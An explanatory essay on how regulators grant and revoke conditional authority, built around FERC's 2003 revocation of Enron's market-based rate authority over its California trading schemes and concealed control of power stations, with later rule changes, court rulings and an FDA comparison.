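# Conditional revocation of regulatory authority when regulated parties game the rules

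## What conditional authority is, and how Enron lost it

Conditional authority is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids or restricts, and it lasts only while the holder meets certain conditions. Examples include banking licences, drug approvals, pilots' certificates and the permits under which driverless cars carry passengers in California. Some conditions are written and others are implied, chiefly that the applicant has told the regulator the truth and will keep doing so. A holder may break a condition outright, or it may game the rules, which means exploiting their wording, measurements or gaps in a way that defeats their purpose, with or without a literal breach. The regulator's most severe response to either is to revoke the authority, after which the holder must apply again to get it back.

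A fine penalizes past conduct but leaves the permission in place, so a company that expects to earn more from gaming the rules than the fine would take can treat the fine as a business cost. Revocation takes away the holder's future earnings from the permission. A product ban applies to every maker of the product, whereas a revocation leaves the holder's competitors free to sell what they sold before. Expiry implies no fault, since a five-year permit lapses after five years however well its holder behaved. Suspension is the closest to revocation, but it withdraws an authority only for a fixed time or until the holder meets set conditions.

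A working scheme has five parts. First, the regulator grants authority after finding that the applicant meets the conditions. Second, the holder must report any change in status, meaning a change in the facts behind that finding. Third, the regulator monitors for what the holder leaves out of its reports, either directly or through somebody closer to the business. Fourth, if monitoring or a complaint turns something up, the regulator must hear the holder and give reasons before it can find that the holder broke a condition. Fifth, the regulator withdraws the authority, which raises the question of what happens to customers and unfinished contracts.

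The model case is Enron, a Houston company that traded electricity and natural gas. On 25 June 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees interstate wholesale sales of both, revoked two Enron subsidiaries' market-based rate authority, which was their permission to sell wholesale electricity at market prices instead of prices tied to cost. Understanding how they had used it requires knowing how California bought and sold power at the time.

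### Wholesale electricity and the California crisis

Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, wholesale electricity prices must be "just and reasonable". Majority staff explained in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Committee Staff Investigation of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Oversight of Enron* (2002) that the regulator traditionally applied this phrase by adding up what it cost a utility to provide the service, including generating equipment, transmission lines, personnel and finance. FERC later reinterpreted the phrase to allow market prices too, reasoning that competition would keep prices reasonable because a seller who overcharged would lose buyers to a rival. That holds only where sellers have rivals and trade honestly. FERC gave permission to charge market prices company by company, to Enron Power Marketing in 1993 and to Enron's retail arm, Enron Energy Services,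 in 1997.

California opened its competitive electricity market in 1998. FERC (2003) described how the market worked in an order issued on the same day as the revocation. A new body, the California Power Exchange, held auctions for each hour of the next day, and every seller in a given hour received the same clearing price. The grid operator, the California Independent System Operator, ran much of the state's transmission network. It had to keep generation and demand equal from moment to moment because little electricity can be stored, so it held a final "real-time" market to cover any imbalance left by earlier trading.

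Traders filed schedules with the grid operator, stating how much power they planned to put into the network and where, and how much they planned to take out. A transmission path was congested when the schedules on it added up to more than it could carry. The operator then charged traders who had scheduled power in the congested direction and paid those whose schedules relieved the congestion, either by cutting the flow or by sending power the opposite way, as a "counterflow". The operator based these payments on the schedules, and several of Enron's schemes depended on that.

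The design had other weak points. California required its three big private utilities to sell all their generation into the Power Exchange and buy all their power from it, and the state had frozen their retail prices. While wholesale power cost less than the frozen price, the utilities used the margin to pay off old investments. In 2000 wholesale prices rose above the frozen price. The utilities responded by understating their demand in the day-ahead auction, which held down the price there, and leaving the rest for the real-time market, where prices were capped. On 26 August 2000, for instance, Pacific Gas and Electric expected to need 9,060 megawatts between noon and one o'clock but bought only 3,813 in the auction. The real-time market, meant to supply less than 5 per cent of demand, had to supply the rest. When it ran short, the operator bought emergency power outside the market at prices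 above the cap to avoid blackouts.

Enron caused less of the crisis than its later reputation suggests. FERC's staff investigated for a year, and their final report, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (March 2003), upheld the agency's earlier view that supply shortfalls and "a fatally flawed market design" were the root causes. The market had worked well for two years and saved Californians billions of dollars, until the Pacific Northwest ran out of cheap hydropower to send south. Manipulation made the crisis worse, and the shortage made manipulation easier. In the report's chapter on trading, the staff also found no evidence that the schemes had contributed to the blackouts, since false congestion raises prices without changing the physical flow of power.

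The crisis eased in June 2001. The average real-time price fell from $275 per megawatt-hour in May to $104, and monthly congestion costs fell from $7 million to $0.5 million. FERC credited its expanded price controls with removing the opportunity to profit from gaming, but those controls took effect only on 20 June, so they cannot explain all of the month's fall.

### Payment for congestion relief when no power moves

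Enron's traders called their best-known scheme "Death Star", and FERC calls it circular scheduling. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the path from northern to southern California can carry 1,000 megawatts, sellers have scheduled 1,100 southward for a certain hour, and the operator pays $30 for each megawatt-hour of northward counterflow.

1. A trader schedules 100 megawatts to enter California from Arizona, run north along the crowded path and leave at the Oregon border. In the operator's accounts the net southward flow drops to 1,000 megawatts and the congestion disappears.
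2. The operator credits the trader with 100 × $30 = $3,000.
3. The trader schedules another 100 megawatts from Oregon back to Arizona, over lines outside California that the operator does not run. Transmission fees for the whole loop come to $8 per megawatt-hour, or $800.
4. The schedules now form a ring. Whatever leaves Arizona on paper comes back to Arizona on paper, so no power station has to generate anything and no customer receives anything. The 1,100 megawatts still head south.

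The trader makes a profit of $2,200 for the hour. The operator has paid $3,000 for relief it did not get, and must still deal with an overloaded path when the hour arrives. In general, a trader who schedules *q* megawatts round the loop, at a congestion payment of *p* and transmission fees of *c* per megawatt-hour, earns *q*(*p* − *c*) an hour. The scheme is profitable whenever *p* is greater than *c*, and the trader needs no electricity to run it.

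The grid operator's own analysts were a little more cautious about the harm. The California ISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) allowed that a circular schedule could lower congestion charges in the day-ahead market, because the operator's simplified network model would treat the loop as a detour for other people's power. It also described an operational danger. If the operator's staff had to cut an import at one border in an emergency, and that import was half of a loop, they would also remove the source of a counterflow they were counting on somewhere else.

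Nobody established exactly how much Enron earned this way. The analysts searched for equal-sized imports and exports by the same trader in the same hour that had together earned congestion payments, and put Enron's total at about $2.8 million. The California ISO's *Addendum to October 4, 2002 Report* (2003), which used a corrected program, raised the figure to about $5.3 million for 1998 to 2002 and put the total for another trader, Coral Power, at $6.4 million. The analysts offered these as upper bounds, because a real shipment from Arizona to Oregon looks the same in the operator's records as half of a loop. When they checked the industry's shipment tags for a sample, most did not hold enough information to tell the two apart. The search could also miss loops that a trader had split into unequal pieces or shared with a partner. Even so, the sum is small beside the more than $500 million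 that FERC's staff estimated Enron made in 2000 and 2001 from speculating on its own online trading platform, EnronOnline.

The remaining schemes that FERC counted against Enron also relied on false statements to the grid operator. In the table, "non-firm" power is power the supplier may interrupt, and "reserves" are generating capacity the operator pays to keep on standby.

| Scheme | What the trader did | Where the money came from |
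|---|---|---|
| False import ("Ricochet") | Bought Californian power ahead of time, parked it on paper with a company outside the state, and bought it back for a small fee | The operator paid more than the price cap for what it took to be imported power |
| Cutting non-firm | Scheduled non-firm power that it could not or would not deliver, then cancelled once the hour-ahead market, which comes before the real-time one, had closed | It kept the congestion payment |
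| "Wheel Out" | Scheduled power over a border line known to be out of service, then a counterflow | A congestion payment for a flow that the operator was certain to cut |
| "Load Shift" | Overstated demand in one zone and understated it in another, then corrected both | Payment for the apparent relief, and a higher return on transmission rights |
| Paper trading ("Get Shorty") | Sold reserves that it did not have, then bought them back more cheaply | The price difference between the two markets |
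| Double selling | Sold reserves, then sold the same capacity again as energy | Two payments for one resource |
| Selling non-firm as firm | Bought interruptible power outside California and sold it as guaranteed | It avoided the cost of the backup that guaranteed power requires |

Some of these practices were short-lived. Enron collected $54,000 by cutting non-firm schedules on three days in June and July 2000. The grid operator issued a notice forbidding this on 21 July, and it stopped. Enron was the only company that FERC found selling non-firm power as firm, while most of the other practices had many suspected users.

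The table omits one famous scheme, "Fat Boy". Through much of 2000, Enron overstated its customers' demand by 500 to 1,000 megawatts so that it could deliver surplus power and collect the real-time price. FERC held that these false schedules violated the grid operator's tariff, its filed rules and prices. Yet FERC asked nobody to give back the profits, and it left the scheme out of its findings of gaming against Enron. In this scheme the power was real, and the traders were responding to the utilities' own false schedules. The operator had often encouraged them because the extra supply helped it avoid blackouts, and they received the market price but did not set it. FERC was evidently judging how a false schedule affected the market as well as whether it was false.

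In the Los Angeles Times' *Did Enron Trading Ploys Cross Line?*, Gary Ackerman of the Western Power Trading Forum, an industry group, defended most of the strategies as "pure arbitrage", the ordinary business of buying low in one market and selling high in another. FERC's staff accepted this defence for one strategy, the export of Californian power to states with higher prices, which they attributed to mismatched rules. The defence does not cover Death Star or the sale of non-existent reserves, because in those cases the trader has nothing to sell. In *MPS Merchant Services, Inc. v. FERC* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld FERC's conclusion that other companies had violated the tariff between May and October 2000.

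### The findings of June 2003

Enron's lawyers described the schemes in memos in December 2000, CBS News reported, and an outside lawyer's supervisor had edited one memo to stress how deceptive some of the strategies were. Enron's assistant general counsel later told senators that he had quickly ordered the practices stopped, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawyer says he warned Enron officials*. But according to the grid operator's figures, Enron was overstating its demand again from August to November 2001. FERC saw the memos only in 2002, when Enron handed them over, and published them that May.

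On 26 March 2003 FERC issued its *Order Proposing Revocation of Market-Based Rate Authority*, a show-cause order, which tells a holder to explain why a proposed sanction should not follow. In it, FERC stated two conditions on which Enron had held its authority. The first, implicit in every such grant, was "a presumption that a company's behavior will not involve fraud, deception or misrepresentation". The second was an explicit instruction, given when FERC granted the authority, that the Enron companies promptly report any change in status that departed from the characteristics FERC had relied on.

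Three months later, in its *Order Revoking Market-Based Rate Authorities and Terminating Blanket Marketing Certificates* (2003), FERC found that they had broken both. It found that the companies had engaged in gaming, through the schemes in the table and circular scheduling, and separately that they had failed to report their growing influence and control over other companies' facilities. In the same order, FERC withdrew the gas-trading certificates of six Enron companies for sham trades and price manipulation on EnronOnline.

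Enron's hidden control of power stations is less famous than Death Star, but it bears more directly on the grounds for Enron's permission. A seller that owns few power stations looks harmless to a regulator checking for dominance. In another order of 25 June, which opened proceedings against Enron's partners, FERC (2003) described how Enron acquired the use of power stations without buying them. Enron first offered a small utility a service, such as filing its schedules for a fee. As the relationship grew, the fee became a share of the profits, typically half on energy sales and a quarter on reserves, and Enron took over more of the decisions. One section of an internal presentation was headed "Gaining Control of Assets". A staff handbook listed whom to ring when Californian prices were high: Glendale or Valley Electric to bring in more imports, and the city of Redding to generate more. In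 August 2000 Enron put the amount it "touched/managed" at 3,500 megawatts a day. FERC's file showed none of this, because Enron had neither filed the agreements nor told FERC about them.

Enron did not dispute the facts, only the conclusions FERC drew from them. On the partnerships, it conceded that FERC could revoke the authority of a seller whose market share had grown too large, but argued that FERC had neither measured the change in Enron's share nor shown that the new share was excessive. It added that power marketers did not have to report a business relationship in itself, and that many such relationships lay outside FERC's jurisdiction. On prices, it argued that FERC had to use cost evidence to determine the range of reasonable prices, then show how much of any excess came from gaming. High prices alone proved nothing, it said, because demand had been rising and nobody had been building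 power stations. Even if gaming was illegal and had raised a price, Enron argued, those facts would not establish a violation of the section of the Federal Power Act on which FERC relied.

In response to the argument about prices, FERC cited the guilty pleas of two former Enron executives, Timothy Belden and Jeffrey Richter, who had admitted filing false schedules to create the appearance of congestion and raise the fees for relieving it. Enron therefore received more than it would have with accurate schedules, and FERC held that a rate produced by schedules not backed by actual energy was outside any reasonable range. FERC replied to the argument about market share that Enron's failure to report its new influence was itself a harm, because it had deprived FERC of the chance to judge whether the companies should still be selling at market prices.

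The reply on market share is the stronger of the two. It rests on facts that Enron did not contest, and it needs no estimate of what prices would have been in an honest market. It also avoids rewarding the companies that conceal best, which would happen if a regulator had to measure a concealed fact before punishing the concealment. The reply on prices establishes intent and direction, but not the size of the effect. FERC could accept that gap partly because it was withdrawing a privilege. It noted that nothing in the Federal Power Act entitles a company to sell at market-based rates. The act requires only that rates be just and reasonable, and cost-based rates were the traditional way of meeting that test. FERC also rejected Enron's procedural objections, including a demand for a full trial-type hearing.

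### A sanction on a bankrupt company

Enron could still sell electricity after the revocation. FERC's news release *Commission Revokes Enron's Market-Based Rate Authority, Blanket Gas Certificates Terminated* (2003) explains that a company that loses this authority may sell power at rates tied to its cost of service, but needs permission each time it wants to change them. This returns a utility with power stations to the old regime, but it comes close to a ban for a trading company, which makes its money from differences between market prices.

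By June 2003, though, Enron had hardly any trading left to lose. It had filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, and its main gas-trading arm had sold its trading platform the following March. Enron Power Marketing, the company at the centre of the case, identified no continuing activity that required the authority. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Commission Watch* (2003) reported that Governor Gray Davis of California compared punishing Enron to "beating a dead horse" and was even angrier that the day's other orders brought ratepayers so little relief.

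The revocation barely punished Enron, but FERC defended it on other grounds. Any company that emerged from the bankruptcy would have to apply again, so nobody could buy a surviving subsidiary and carry on under its old permission. The commissioners were also addressing the rest of the industry. They called this their first "death-penalty case", and the chairman, Pat Wood, spoke of sending "a clear signal". That signal was limited, because a healthy competitor could reasonably wonder whether FERC would do the same to a company with customers, employees and a future.

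FERC had few other heavy sanctions available. Its staff were asking Congress to expand its power to impose civil penalties, and for the other gaming cases it proposed to make companies surrender their unjust profits. Commissioner William Massey, dissenting in part from the order on Enron's partners, thought that remedy too weak because all sales are made at a single clearing price. If a trader sells 100 megawatt-hours in a hypothetical market of 10,000 and raises the price by $10, buyers overpay by $100,000, but the trader gains only $1,000. Returning that gain leaves buyers $99,000 short and the trader no worse off than if it had never tried.

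### FERC's own record

The committee staff who investigated FERC's oversight in 2002 concluded that the agency had been "no match for a determined Enron". They found that FERC's rules and monitoring were too weak to catch dealings within a corporate group, such as the loans of about $1 billion that Enron took out through two pipeline subsidiaries, against the pipelines' assets, shortly before its bankruptcy. In May 2001 FERC's staff had looked into EnronOnline and Enron's finances and asked some of the right questions, but they settled for incomplete or incorrect answers. In California, FERC had information raising concerns about market power as early as 1998, but it waited nearly two years after the first allegations of abuse before opening a formal inquiry into individual companies.

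The fourth failure concerned wind farms. Federal law gave certain small producers preferential rates, on condition that utilities did not own more than half of them. Enron had bought a utility, so it transferred half-shares in its wind farms to outside parties. Some of these sales appear to have been shams. Enron notified FERC of each sale in writing, with revealing details, and in some cases asked for approval. FERC made little or no inquiry. Here Enron reported the change and FERC failed to examine it, the reverse of what happened with the partnerships.

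The majority staff alone wrote the memorandum, and they had Enron's internal papers, which FERC had lacked at the time. They conceded that they could not be sure earlier exposure would have prevented the company's collapse. But lacking those papers does not fully excuse FERC, because its own files held the wind-farm notices and a warning from Southern California Edison, one of the three big utilities. Edison's analysts had found signs of Fat Boy, Ricochet and Load Shift in the market data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FERC Told by Edison of Market Rigging by Enron* (2002), Edison gave FERC's investigators the warning in writing in August 2000. FERC revoked Enron's authority thirty-four months later, and Enron had been bankrupt for more than half of that time.

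## What the grant presumes and how it defines gaming

A regulator can check only part of what it needs to know before it grants an authority. It can examine an applicant's power stations, accounts or trial results, but it has to take the applicant's future conduct, and often other things, on trust. These assumptions determine what can go wrong later and whether withdrawing the authority implies that the holder did anything wrong.

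### What the regulator takes on trust

Market-based rates depend on honest conduct, and even critics of FERC accept that the grant rests on a forecast. Gergen, Cannon and Tewksbury, in *Market-Based Ratemaking and the Western Energy Crisis of 2000 and 2001*, thought that FERC interfered too much with prices during the California crisis. They read the case law as allowing FERC to let the market set rates if it first makes a reasoned finding that competition is likely, and if market participants have some means of redress if the forecast proves wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) reasoned similarly about power contracts. FERC normally presumes that a rate negotiated between two companies is reasonable, but unlawful market activity that directly affects the negotiations removes the basis for that presumption, as fraud or duress would.

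FERC also trusts that certain facts will stay true, chiefly that the seller lacks market power, the ability to raise prices by holding back supply. *Market-Based Rates for Wholesale Sales of Electric Energy, Capacity and Ancillary Services* (2008) reaffirmed two screening tests that FERC had adopted the year before. Both use a seller's uncommitted capacity, which is the generation it owns or controls by contract, plus its long-term firm purchases, minus operating reserves, its own customers' needs and its long-term firm sales.

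For the market-share screen, the seller calculates its share of the market's total uncommitted capacity in each of the four seasons and compares it with a threshold of 20 per cent. A hypothetical seller with 900 megawatts uncommitted in a market of 6,000 has a 15 per cent share and passes. If it then gains control, by contract, of another 500 megawatts already counted in the market total, its share rises to 23 per cent and it fails, even though it has bought no power stations. A seller fails the other screen, for pivotal suppliers, if the market could not meet its annual peak demand without that seller's power.

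A seller that passes both screens is rebuttably presumed to lack this kind of market power. A seller that fails either is presumed to have it, but can try to rebut that presumption with a fuller study. FERC uses historical data and calls its method a "snapshot in time". Because the finding can become outdated from the day of the grant, sellers must report changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further and grants some approvals before the decisive evidence exists. Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, a company may sell a drug for a serious condition once trials show an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real. The FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.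 It can also do so if other evidence shows the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or if the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material.

Withdrawing a drug's approval can take years. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in February 2011 because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no such benefit and no improvement in the babies' health. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the agency withdrew the approval in April 2023 after a public hearing.

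Congress had reformed the procedure in December 2022, too late to apply to that case. The FDA may now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months. Before it withdraws an approval, the FDA must give the company notice and reasons, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a chance to appeal in writing. It must also invite public comment, and convene an advisory committee if the company asks for one and none has yet considered the matter.

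Makena lost its approval because the awaited evidence went against the drug, and nobody had to show that its makers had behaved badly. An electricity seller can likewise come to dominate its market through no fault of its own when a competitor closes a plant. The presumption of honest conduct, by contrast, fails only if the holder does wrong, so the holder can dispute what counts as wrongdoing.

### Implied and written conditions

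Enron raised that dispute over its gas business. It held its gas-trading certificates under a general FERC rule of 1992, and it argued that their only condition concerned the restructuring of affiliated pipelines, which was complete. The rule covered "any negotiated rate", so Enron argued that no price it had negotiated could breach it. Enron also pointed out that FERC's own staff had found "no explicit guidelines or prohibitions for trading gas" in the regulations.

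FERC replied that when it made the rule, it had undertaken to monitor the market through complaints, which would have been pointless if a certificate permitted any conduct, however deceptive. FERC also relied on the purpose of the certificates, which was to let buyers make decisions based on market conditions. Enron's wash trades, prearranged pairs of trades that cancel each other out, had given buyers a false picture of those conditions. On this view, a holder that deliberately undermines the reason for a grant has violated the grant.

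The reply works for wash trades, which have no legitimate use. It is less useful to a company with an aggressive but truthful plan, because a complaints procedure does not show which complaints will succeed. An implied condition can cover conduct that nobody foresaw, but the holder may not learn exactly what it requires until the regulator enforces it. A breach of a written condition is easier to prove. To enforce the reporting duty in Enron's electricity authority, FERC needed to show only that Enron had something to report and had not reported it.

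### California's definition of gaming

Sellers in California had a written rule on gaming. From 1998 the tariffs of the grid operator and the Power Exchange included a monitoring protocol that defined gaming as "taking unfair advantage of the rules and procedures" of either market, to the detriment of the markets' efficiency and of consumers. The definition also covered exploiting congested lines, power station outages and the level of water behind dams. The protocol used a second term, "anomalous market behavior", for conduct that departed significantly from the norm in competitive markets or that led to "unusual or unexplained market outcomes". FERC (2003) quoted the protocol in its gaming order against more than 40 companies and public bodies.

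Gaming under this definition required both a harm and an unfair act. Economists can try to measure the harm, but the definition supplied no test of unfairness. The protocol's legal status was also open to argument. The grid operator and the Power Exchange first submitted it to FERC in 1997 for information only, and it became part of their tariffs because FERC insisted. It also listed gaming under "Practices Subject to Scrutiny", which is not quite a prohibition.

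Enron and other sellers based their defence on these weaknesses. They argued that the protocol was meant to direct the grid operator's monitoring, that it had never expressly barred any trading practice, and that neither the operator nor FERC had previously treated it as a ban. FERC answered that the protocol provided for sanctions and referral to FERC, and that its key function was to put sellers on notice of the "rules of the road".

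### Fair notice, tested on a false import

The sellers argued that they lacked fair notice. In US law, an agency may not penalize a company under a rule unless a company acting in good faith could have worked out beforehand what the rule required. The false import, or "Ricochet", is a good test of this argument. A trader passed off Californian power as imported to escape the price cap, and even the Californian authorities who supported FERC's staff conceded that the protocol did not expressly prohibit this.

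In the traders' defense, the operator was free to buy outside the market at uncapped prices, and its buyers agreed to pay them. FERC itself accepted genuine exports of Californian power to states with higher prices. Both trades avoided a price cap that applied to only some sales, so a trader might reasonably ask how the protocol distinguished legitimate arbitrage from "unfair advantage".

FERC drew the line at false statements. A Ricochet presented power as exported when it had never left California. FERC likewise let a company sell reserves a day ahead and buy them back later at a lower price, but only if it had the generating capacity to supply them. A trader does not need a definition of "unfair" to know that it is misdescribing what it sells, so the complaint about notice is weak on these facts.

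A more specific ban would not have solved the problem. Suppose the tariff had forbidden anyone to export power and import the same quantity on the same day. Traders could have varied the quantities or used two partners. The ban would also have caught honest companies, since FERC listed several innocent reasons for such a pattern:

- A company might send power out of California and back to get round a bottleneck inside the state.
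- An export under an old contract might coincide with an unrelated import from the same party.
- A company might import power on the grid operator's behalf because suppliers would not take the risk that the operator could not pay.

The fair-notice argument is stronger for Fat Boy, the practice of overstating demand, because the grid operator had often encouraged it. FERC sought no money for Fat Boy, so it never had to decide whether a company has fair notice that conduct is forbidden when the market's operator is asking for that conduct.

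### The Market Behavior Rules

On 26 June, the day after it revoked Enron's authority, FERC (2003) proposed to write rules of conduct into every seller's market-based rate authority. In November 2001 it had already proposed a condition against "anticompetitive behavior" and the exercise of market power, and many companies had objected that the wording was vague and too broad.

In November, FERC (2003) adopted six Market Behavior Rules after finding that market-based rate authorizations without "clearly-delineated rules of the road" were unjust and unreasonable. This finding is compatible with its June ruling that sellers in California had known the rules of the road all along, because the Californian protocol covered only California's markets, while the new rules bound sellers across the country. Still, a seller accused under the old wording could fairly treat the new finding as a concession.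 FERC stood by the rules the following May, when it denied rehearing in *Investigation of Terms and Conditions of Public Utility Market-Based Rate Authorizations* (2004).

Four of the six survive in section 35.41 of Title 18 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 18 CFR 35.41.

| Rule of 2003 | What it required of sellers | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit operation | Run power stations and bid supply according to FERC-approved market rules | 35.41(a) |
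| 2. Market manipulation | Avoid actions that have no legitimate business purpose and are meant to, or foreseeably could, manipulate the market | Rescinded in 2006 in favour of a general anti-manipulation rule |
| 3. Communications | Give FERC, grid operators and market monitors accurate and complete information | 35.41(b) |
| 4. Price reporting | Report accurately to publishers of price indices, if reporting at all | 35.41(c) |
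| 5. Records | Keep pricing data for three years | 35.41(d), now five years |
| 6. Related tariffs | Obey existing codes of conduct and not collude in breaches of them | Rescinded in 2006 as unnecessary |

Power companies and consumer advocates both criticized Rule 2. InterGen, a power company, argued that "legitimate" means conforming to accepted standards and that the industry had no such standards. State consumer advocates feared that sellers would invent a business purpose for anything. Several companies wanted FERC to ban only listed acts. FERC refused because it needed to be able to deal with abuses "whose precise form and nature cannot be envisioned today".

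Instead it kept the broad ban and added guidance. It named four examples: wash trades, deals based on false information, creating congestion in order to be paid for relieving it, and collusion. It exempted actions that approved market rules explicitly contemplated or that a grid operator had directed. It also said that a genuine sale to a willing buyer was safe. In choosing a remedy, it would consider how obvious the violation was.

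This solves the drafting problem better than a list or a general ban alone. The examples give companies warning, the general wording covers variations on them, and the promise about remedies protects a company that misjudged a close question. Purpose remained hard to prove, however. A generator would break Rule 2 if it kept a plant idle to raise the price its other plants earned, but not if it did so because of a breakdown or an environmental limit. The idle plant would look the same to an observer in both cases, and FERC acknowledged that it would often have to infer intent from the circumstances.

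### From foreseeable harm to intent

Rule 2 lasted little more than two years. In *Market Manipulation, Market Power, and the Authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Kelliher (2005), then a FERC commissioner, argued that the agency's powers against manipulation were inadequate and that Congress should strengthen them. Congress did so that year in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which adapted securities law to ban any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance." FERC turned the ban into a regulation in January 2006. The next month, with Kelliher as chairman, FERC (2006) rescinded Rule 2.

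The new regulation forbids schemes to defraud, false or misleadingly incomplete statements of material fact, and any practice that operates as a fraud or deceit. It applies to everyone who trades in the markets FERC regulates, whether or not they hold market-based rate authority. FERC must show that the accused acted intentionally or recklessly, whereas Rule 2 required only that manipulation be foreseeable.

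State regulators, grid operators and consumer groups wanted to keep the older test. They argued that FERC should judge a seller's conduct by whether it had made rates unreasonable, regardless of intent. New York's grid operator warned that proving intent would require extensive searches of company records. FERC replied that Congress had chosen intent, and that a second, looser standard for some sellers would treat sellers unevenly. If conduct without fraud made rates unreasonable, FERC could change them. It again declined to list forbidden acts, reasoning that the varieties of fraud are "limited only by the imagination of the perpetrator".

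The change reduced the fair-notice problem, because someone who sets out to deceive can hardly claim surprise and courts have interpreted the words in decades of securities cases. But FERC will find it harder to reach a seller who exploits a badly written rule without deceiving anybody.

The duty of candour in 35.41(b) partly makes up for this. A seller must not give false or misleading information, or leave out material information, in any communication with FERC, approved market monitors and grid operators, or the transmission companies FERC regulates. The rule excepts a seller that exercised due diligence to prevent the error, so FERC does not have to prove intent. A trader who told the grid operator that Californian power was imported would breach this duty even if the trade did not count as gaming.

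### What a written grant needs

A grant drafted with this history in mind would begin by stating what the holder may do, in which markets, and which affiliates share the permission. FERC found that Enron had used its subsidiaries more or less interchangeably, so the grant should also state what happens to the other affiliates when one breaks the rules. It would then give the factual basis for the permission, in figures where possible. A holder told that it controls 900 of 6,000 uncommitted megawatts can see which changes will matter, which it couldn't learn from a bare finding that it lacks market power. If evidence is still to come, as with accelerated approval, the grant should specify the study and the date.

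The duty of candour should protect everyone whose decisions depend on the holder's information, including market operators, and it should not require proof of intent. The definition of gaming then has less to cover. It needs a general ban tied to the purpose of the rules, worked examples, and a safe harbour for conduct that the regulator or market operator requested. It also needs a quick way to add examples, such as the notice California's grid operator used to end the cutting of non-firm schedules.

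The consequences should depend on the kind of failure. In 2006 FERC could choose among revocation, suspension, new conditions, repayment of unjust profits and civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Deliberate deception can justify several of these together. A holder whose market share has grown through no fault of its own may have to give up market prices, but it doesn't deserve a penalty. If a company has misread an unclear rule, the regulator can clarify the rule and enforce it from then on.

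## Reporting duties and undisclosed changes

FERC's finding describes a seller on one day, so FERC depends on later reports to keep the finding accurate. When a seller reports that it has grown, FERC can rerun its tests and then confirm the seller's authority, add conditions or withdraw it. A seller that doesn't report its growth keeps selling at market prices under a finding based on outdated facts.

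FERC relies on two kinds of report. Quarterly transaction reports list the buyer, quantity and price of each sale a seller makes. Change-in-status reports cover what the seller owns and controls, and who owns it. Enron failed to file change-in-status reports when it concealed its control of other companies' power stations, but the main court rulings concern transaction reports.

FERC receives both kinds of report after the event. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Sempra Generation v. Public Utils. Comm'n*, explains that reviewing sales beforehand would be costly and impractical for FERC because there are so many and most are short. But a regulator that learns of a sale months later can't prevent it, so it needs a retroactive remedy. In 2002 FERC said that it had no such remedy for bad reports.

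### The *Lockyer* ruling

In March 2002 California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, filed a complaint with FERC against the companies that had sold power in the state during the crisis. FERC rejected most of it. California, which said up to $2.8 billion in refunds was at stake, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court decided the case in *State of California, Ex Rel. Bill Lockyer v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2004), usually called *Lockyer*.

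California argued first that market-based rates were illegal altogether. The Federal Power Act requires sellers to file their rates and keep them open to the public, but a seller with market-based rate authority files a document that contains no price. The Supreme Court had already stopped the agencies that regulated trucking and telephone companies from dispensing with filed rates, even where competition was strong.

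The judges distinguished those cases because the other agencies had relied on competition alone, whereas FERC first found that a seller lacked market power and then required reports that it could use to tell whether the market was setting the price. FERC told the court that it was not defending a system based on market forces alone.

FERC won the first half of the case with that argument but lost the second half because of it. FERC admitted that several large sellers, including Williams, Dynegy, Mirant and Reliant, had reported combined sales instead of individual ones for the last quarter of 2000 and all of 2001. Suppose a seller supplies 1,000 megawatt-hours at $50 and another 100 at $1,000 during a shortage. If it reports 1,100 megawatt-hours at an average of $136, nobody reading the report will notice the $1,000 sales. FERC had called this a compliance issue and told the companies to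 refile the reports properly.

The Ninth Circuit replied that FERC "cannot have it both ways". If the reports were essential to the legality of market rates, FERC could not dismiss their absence. If they were a formality, the only serious check was the original finding, which "may bear little or no relation to the realities of subsequent circumstances". Without the reports nobody could challenge a price, so in practice the seller had no filed rate. The court concluded that FERC had the power to order refunds for the period and left that decision to the agency.

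### How much reporting is enough

FERC rewrote its market-rate policy in 2007, and consumer advocates and three states' attorneys general challenged it. They pointed out that the *Lockyer* judges had wrongly assumed in their 2004 opinion that each seller filed a new market analysis every four months. FERC conceded that the interval was three years, and that sellers with less than 500 megawatts who met certain other criteria did not have to file updates.

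In October 2011, three different judges upheld the policy anyway in the Ninth Circuit's *Montana Consumer Counsel v. FERC*. They held that FERC could choose the timetable as long as the reports were frequent enough for it to do its job, and noted that it could investigate a seller between reviews. They also warned that "without enforcement, there is little reason to believe that sellers will police themselves", and left open a challenge to FERC's practice as opposed to its written policy.

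The court should have given the correction more weight. A seller can acquire market power, profit from it and lose it in the three years between reviews. The longer the interval, the more FERC depends on sellers to report changes as they happen.

The court reviewed FERC's practice in 2015. After *Lockyer*, FERC had ordered a hearing on whether bad reports had led to unreasonable prices, but the only proof it allowed was that a seller had reached a 20 per cent share under the "hub-and-spoke" test, which FERC had used during the crisis. The test measured a seller's share of generating capacity in its own area and in each area directly connected to it. California offered no such analysis because it thought the test missed the ways sellers had actually raised prices, and FERC dismissed the case.

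In the Ninth Circuit's *California Ex Rel. Harris v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2015), Judge Sidney Thomas, who had also written *Lockyer*, held that FERC had treated two requirements as one. Under its approach, a seller with a 19 per cent market share could have reported nothing without consequence. The court told FERC to ask instead whether deficient reports had hidden manipulation or a build-up of market power.

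Only two sellers, Hafslund and TransCanada, remained in the case when FERC ruled two decades after the crisis. In the *Order on Initial Decision* (2021), the commissioners agreed that both had broken the reporting rules, but ordered no refunds. They found that even proper reports would not have exposed the schemes. To recognize a sale of non-existent reserves, for example, an analyst would have needed to know the seller's bids and whether each sale took place a day or an hour ahead, and the reports did not have to include either. FERC also had quicker sources, such as the grid operator's data.

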